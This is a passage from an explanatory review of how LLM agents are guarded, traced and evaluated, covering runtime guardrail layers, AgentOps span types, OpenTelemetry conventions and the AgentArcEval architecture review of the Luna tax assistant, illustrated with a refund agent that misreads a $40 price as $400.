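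Koch argues that a runtime guardrail suits a requirement if the system can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear, and the harm would be hard to undo. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent may order only from approved suppliers, and a person must approve anything above €5,000. Both rules are good candidates for runtime checks. Koch would limit the agent to the systems it needs partly by design, through narrow credentials, and partly at runtime, by authorising specific tools and actions. Judging whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly is too complex for a simple rule, so Koch assigns that question to design, audits and human review.

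Koch also asks designers to name the evidence each control will produce and the person or team accountable for it. For the limit on refunds, the evidence might be a signed log entry and the accountable person might be the head of customer service. Shamsujjoha and colleagues' design options cover what a guardrail does and where, but not who is accountable for it. Koch's method is a proposal with one worked example, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to safer agents.

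*The CASE Framework* (2026) offers some evidence from real failures, assigning each incident to the first layer of control that could have stopped it. Of the incidents assigned to the agent's own control loop, 68% also involved weaknesses in supervision and 83% in engineering operations. Even so, by definition, a control in the loop could have stopped each of these incidents.

### How far the Data61 design answers these points

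The team's design already contains some of the remedies. Its guardrails for tools include access controls and limits on what a tool can do, and the 2023 architecture allows lists of permitted actions. But the design presents these as kinds of guardrail and has no method like Koch's for deciding what to enforce through permissions. The 2023 guardrails also sit between the model and other components, so they can miss an action that takes another route. Xia and colleagues found such a gap in 2026, when a rule that protected a file covered one set of tools but not another.

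The taxonomy includes both fixed rules and machine learning, the combination that did best in Yang's test, but presents them as alternatives, with no instruction to combine them. A shop could use the same language model for all six refund checks and still follow the architecture, but it would probably get much less than six layers of protection.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the Data61 taxonomy the closest forerunner of their own work, but they object to organising layers by artifact and would instead organise them by when the necessary information becomes available. For example, before a refund agent looks anything up, a guardrail can check whether the customer may make the request. Checking the price and any earlier refund requires the order record, and whether the payment goes through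 correctly can be checked only as it happens.

Their layers check different things, so all three have to succeed, whereas one success is enough in the Swiss cheese model. The probability that all three succeed is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If a designer knows only that each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent, because the chance that any of them fails is at most 3%. The 99% figure is hard to establish. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such figures from agents' records as an open problem, and they illustrate their proposal with a care robot but don't report a test.

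Shamsujjoha and colleagues at Data61 did not test their layers in a running agent either. They left operational validation outside the scope of their paper and planned to build guardrail services for a scientific agent platform as future work. They checked the taxonomy against the literature and expert feedback, and warn that it may need changes for agents in healthcare or finance. A test of the layers would have to run each guardrail on the same set of bad actions, as Yang did, and count how many of those actions got past all of them.

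## How can people see what an agent did and judge its design?

The black box recorder in the 2023 architecture is meant to show where a bad refund began, but its designers said little about what to store for each kind of step. Dong, Lu and Zhu addressed that question in November 2024 in *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents*. Observability is the ability to understand what happens inside an agent from the recorded inputs and outputs of its parts.

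The team uses "AgentOps" to mean development and operations practices adapted to agents. The team also found a separate product of the same name by searching GitHub. This product logs model calls, tool use and other actions, and lets developers replay a session.

### The tool survey

Dong and colleagues looked for tools on GitHub, in a curated list for developers, and in market maps by two investment firms. A tool had to help people build or run agents and have well-organised online documentation. The second version of the paper, which has a new title, gives a total of 17 tools, but one table lists 16 and the feature comparison lists 15. All 15 offer tracing, which records an agent's actions, and six offer guardrails, which restrain them. So whichever count is right, tracing was a standard feature by late 2024, and guardrails were less common.

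Some of the tools also help developers evaluate what they have recorded. With LangSmith, for example, developers can separately evaluate the final answer, a single step (such as the choice of tool) and the whole sequence of steps.

### Traces and spans

A trace records one request from start to finish, and a span records one operation within it. The first span covers the whole request, and the others nest beneath it. Each span can hold a name, start time, duration, inputs, outputs, errors, and measures such as the number of tokens used. It also identifies its parent span and can link to other spans.

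Dong and colleagues describe nine types:

| Span | Key data |
|---|---|
| Agent | Role and persona |
| Reasoning | Context, retrieved knowledge, rules applied, conclusion |
| Planning | Goal, constraints, context, earlier plans |
| Workflow | Tasks, the order they depend on, operating conditions, past runs |
| Task | Description, status and result |
| Tool | Name, version and settings |
| Evaluation | Test cases, measures and results |
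| Guardrail | Action taken (such as block or filter) and the artifact it applied to |
| Model | Name, version and settings |

An agent can produce several plans. Each plan becomes one workflow, made up of tasks that can call tools and models. An evaluation can cover an agent, a plan or a workflow, while guardrails can monitor every other type of span. The list of span types has none for a person's decision, so a shop whose staff approve large refunds would have to add one.

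### Locating a wrong payment

Suppose the refund agent again misreads the price of the $40 kettle as $400, but this time the payment guardrail lets the refund through. A shortened trace might look like this:

| No. | Span | Parent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent: refund clerk | None | Customer's email | Reply confirming a $400 refund |
| 2 | Planning | 1 | Refund a cracked kettle | Find order, check policy, pay, reply |
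| 3 | Workflow | 1 | The plan | All tasks completed |
| 4 | Task: find order | 3 | Customer's account | Price paid: $400 |
| 5 | Tool: order lookup | 4 | Order number | Price paid: $40.00 |
| 6 | Model | 4 | Order record showing $40.00 | Price paid: $400 |
| 7 | Task: pay | 3 | Refund of $400 | Completed |
| 8 | Guardrail on payment tool | 7 | Refund $400, limit $400 | Allowed |
| 9 | Tool: payment | 7 | $400 to original card | Paid |

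An investigator can start at the payment and work backwards to the first wrong figure. The order system returned the right price in span 5, and the model misread it in span 6. The guardrail in span 8 then compared the refund with the model's figure instead of the order record, so it could not catch the mistake. The shop needs to change both the guardrail and the step that reads the price. Without the trace, the shop might have blamed the order system or the payment service.

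The investigator still has to infer from the matching numbers that the guardrail's limit came from span 6. Dong and colleagues say they may have missed some tools and some useful data, including links and interactions between steps. They left case studies and a prototype for future work, so their paper doesn't show that developers with these records find faults faster.

### What newer tracing covers

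Industry has since moved towards a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, is developing shared names for the operations of AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and using agents, with fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the token count. According to Greptime (2026), releases up to May 2026 added records for evaluations, document retrieval and workflows.

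OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The list of operations in an April 2026 copy of the agent conventions had no entry for a guardrail's decision. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) treats such decisions as necessary for diagnosis and gives them their own spans, along with the identity of each agent and the messages between agents. Its traces typically contain tens to a few hundred spans, so an investigator would usually need software to search them.

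Traces may also leave out details to protect privacy. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the conventions record the full content of prompts, tool calls and results only if the developer opts in. If the shop didn't opt in, its trace would show that the agent called the payment tool but might not show the amounts, which are needed to find the mistake. Opting in would give the shop another copy of its customers' data to protect.

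Developers know how to trace a request across handoffs between agents, but they don't always do it. The system in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can put a trace's identifying information in the messages that agents exchange, so the receiving agent's work is recorded in the same trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log, so engineers have to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another.

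A complete trace can also look normal when the decision is wrong. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every span finishes successfully, as it does in the $400 refund, so an alarm that responds only to errors would miss both.

Wang, Pei and colleagues tested whether software could find such faults in 96 runs of small workflows, including order processing. They changed one decision in each of 72 runs, for example by making the agent select the wrong order. Their detector flagged all 72 and none of the 24 clean runs, and a second component identified the exact faulty step every time. However, faults in real agents may be much less clear-cut than a single planted mistake.

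The timing of the response mattered more than the exact diagnosis:

| Response to faults | Correct final result | No unsafe operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run fails | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Interrupt the run when a fault appears | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Interrupt and identify the faulty step | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Repair after the run almost always corrected the final result, but it couldn't undo operations such as updating the wrong order. Identifying the faulty step shortened the repair, although its effect on the overall pass rate was not statistically significant. All the settings used the same monitoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much the records contributed.

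It is harder to record why an agent made a decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish information that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. For example, an outdated refund policy in the agent's memory could cause a payment without justifying it. The AgentOps reasoning span lists the knowledge the agent retrieved but has no field showing which item supports which conclusion. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, similarly criticize OpenTelemetry because its spans don't record where an agent's reasoning came from or whether its memory is current.

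Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to action, and few reports of traces that reveal tampering. The span data in the AgentOps taxonomy don't include a way to detect tampering, although the team had suggested a blockchain for its black box recorder a year earlier. If the shop used a trace without this protection to settle a dispute with a supplier, the supplier could claim that someone had edited it.

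### AgentArcEval

People can use a trace to explain a mistake after it happens. In October 2025, Lu and colleagues proposed AgentArcEval, a method for judging a design before mistakes happen. It adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), in which stakeholders help write scenarios and analysts examine how the design would respond. Rick Kazman, who helped create ATAM, is a co-author.

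AgentArcEval has ten steps:

1. Understand the agent's goals.
2. Review the regulations, standards and policies that apply to it.
3. Identify the quality and guardrail requirements, with a measure for each.
4. Review the current architecture.
5. Write scenarios for the situations the agent will face.
6. Rank them by importance, risk and relevance to the goals.
7. Analyse how well the architecture handles them, and note risks and trade-offs.
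8. Recommend improvements.
9. Monitor risks while the agent runs.
10. Update and re-rank the scenarios as conditions change, then repeat the analysis.

The project's own architects or outside experts can use the method after the first design, either before or after deployment. Lu and colleagues also suggest building it into the agent for continuous evaluation, but they warn that evaluating and changing an architecture after deployment is expensive.

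Lu and colleagues argue that agents need a new method partly because an agent decides much of its own structure at runtime. It can break a goal into tasks, choose tools, and trade cost against convenience for the user. An architect can't specify all these choices in advance but can set boundaries, such as a spending limit or a fallback when something fails. They therefore call guardrails the "principal architectural control point". In the refund example, the shop might let the agent choose between a refund and a replacement but cap any payment at the order value. The argument is persuasive for choices with clear limits, though the $400 payment shows that a reviewer also has to check where the guardrail gets its information.

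Lu and colleagues supply eleven general scenarios to help with the fifth step. They say they included a scenario only if it had occurred in a real deployment and they could write it in a standard format with a measurable response.

| Quality | Situation | How to judge the response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A user sets a goal, or the agent suggests one | Match between the result and the user's expectation |
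| Adaptability | Feedback arrives from a user or an automatic evaluator | Rate of successful adaptation, time taken |
| Efficiency | A request resembles earlier work | Response time, cost |
| Privacy | A user, model, tool or other source supplies sensitive data | Share of the data protected |
| Security | Someone attacks the agent, or it detects a vulnerability | Time to detect and recover |
| Fairness | A result shows bias | Rates of detection and successful correction |
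| Availability | A tool fails or something else interrupts the work | Recovery time, uptime, rates of success and resolution |
| Observability | Someone needs a diagnosis in real time | Detail and completeness of the logs |
| Transparency | A user or auditor asks for an explanation | Share of users who understand it, time taken |
| Safety | An event could lead to harmful behaviour | Rates of detection, prevention and human intervention, time taken |
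| Contestability | Someone disputes a decision | Time to resolve it, share of disputes that lead to a correction |

Each scenario has six parts: a source, a stimulus, an environment, the artifacts affected, a response and a measure. For the refund agent, a customer (the source) might dispute a refusal (the stimulus) during the holiday rush (the environment). The dispute would affect the agent's memory and its stored decision (the artifacts). The agent would explain the refusal and pass the case to staff (the response), and the measure might be the share of disputes that staff resolve within two days.

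The observability scenario uses the AgentOps spans but doesn't include the guardrail span among those to log. This omission is odd because the method makes guardrails the main point of control, and a designer should add the span.

### The Luna case

Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to official rulings. Luna used OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. The evaluators worked with Luna's architects, developers and product managers, and chose seven of the eleven qualities as the most relevant, leaving out security, safety, fairness and availability.

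| Quality and priority | Target | Main change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, high | At least 95% accuracy in giving relevant responses, and 95% correct references | Split rulings into smaller pieces for search, and have a model re-rank the results |
| Transparency, high | At least 95% of users understand the explanation, and at least 95% of references are correct | List every legal source and the model version |
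| Contestability, high | Review and resolve every disputed case within 48 hours | Track how each dispute is resolved |
| Privacy, high | Filter 99% of sensitive data | Extend guardrails from the user's prompt to all components |
| Adaptability, medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | Add a memory for feedback |
| Efficiency, medium | Under one second for a question already answered | Look for an earlier answer first |
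| Observability, medium | Log all queries, responses and feedback | Add an AgentOps layer across all components |

Every figure in the table is a target that Lu and colleagues took from the project's requirements and governance needs. They report no measurements of Luna before or after the changes, so readers can't tell whether the new design reached 95% accuracy or answered repeated questions in under a second. Some of the targets are also debatable. If Luna handled 10,000 pieces of sensitive information, a filter that caught 99% of them would still let 100 through.

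The case shows the trade-offs more clearly. The team kept a single prompt template because generating several prompts would require more model calls. It rejected a knowledge graph because frequent updates would be costly, although the graph might have better captured the relations between questions and rules. It accepted the extra time and expense of re-ranking to make the search more accurate.

Luna collects new private rulings weekly instead of daily, also to save money. This could conflict with reusing earlier answers. The design requires Luna to check that an earlier answer still matches current law, but if it checks against its own copy of the rulings, that copy could be a week out of date.

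Lu and colleagues also map Luna onto the team's reference architecture and conclude that it contains the main components. But the review had just added the memory, the AgentOps layer and the wider guardrails, which partly explains the match. The architecture had no explicit place for Luna's data preparation modules, which Lu and colleagues treat as auxiliary. As with MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, the mapping is weak evidence that the architecture is complete.

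The review found gaps in the earlier design, which had no support for adaptability, efficiency or observability as the scenarios defined them. Nobody compared the review with an ordinary ATAM review, which might have found the same gaps. Two of the paper's authors also work for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the method from a limited number of projects and started the scenarios from their own experience, and that the method and scenarios could become outdated. They plan to let others contribute and to report comparisons from more agents.

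### Feeding results back into the design

Targets like Luna's are useful only if someone tests them and acts on the results. In *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools and frameworks. In 125 of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before deployment. Only 39 academic sources reported using the results to improve the design, compared with 22 of the 27 tools and frameworks.

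Data61's evaluation process starts with a plan based on users' goals, governance requirements and the initial architecture. Developers test the agent before release and continue to evaluate it in operation, looking at intermediate steps as well as final results. The findings can lead to adjustments while the agent runs or to changes in its prompts, tools, architecture or model during redevelopment. They also lead to new test cases.

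The shop could turn the refund agent's faulty trace into a test in which the order record shows $40.00 and the proposed refund is $400. The guardrail should block the payment even when the model reports the wrong price. The catalogue's agent evaluator could run this test whenever the shop changes the model, the prompt or the guardrail.
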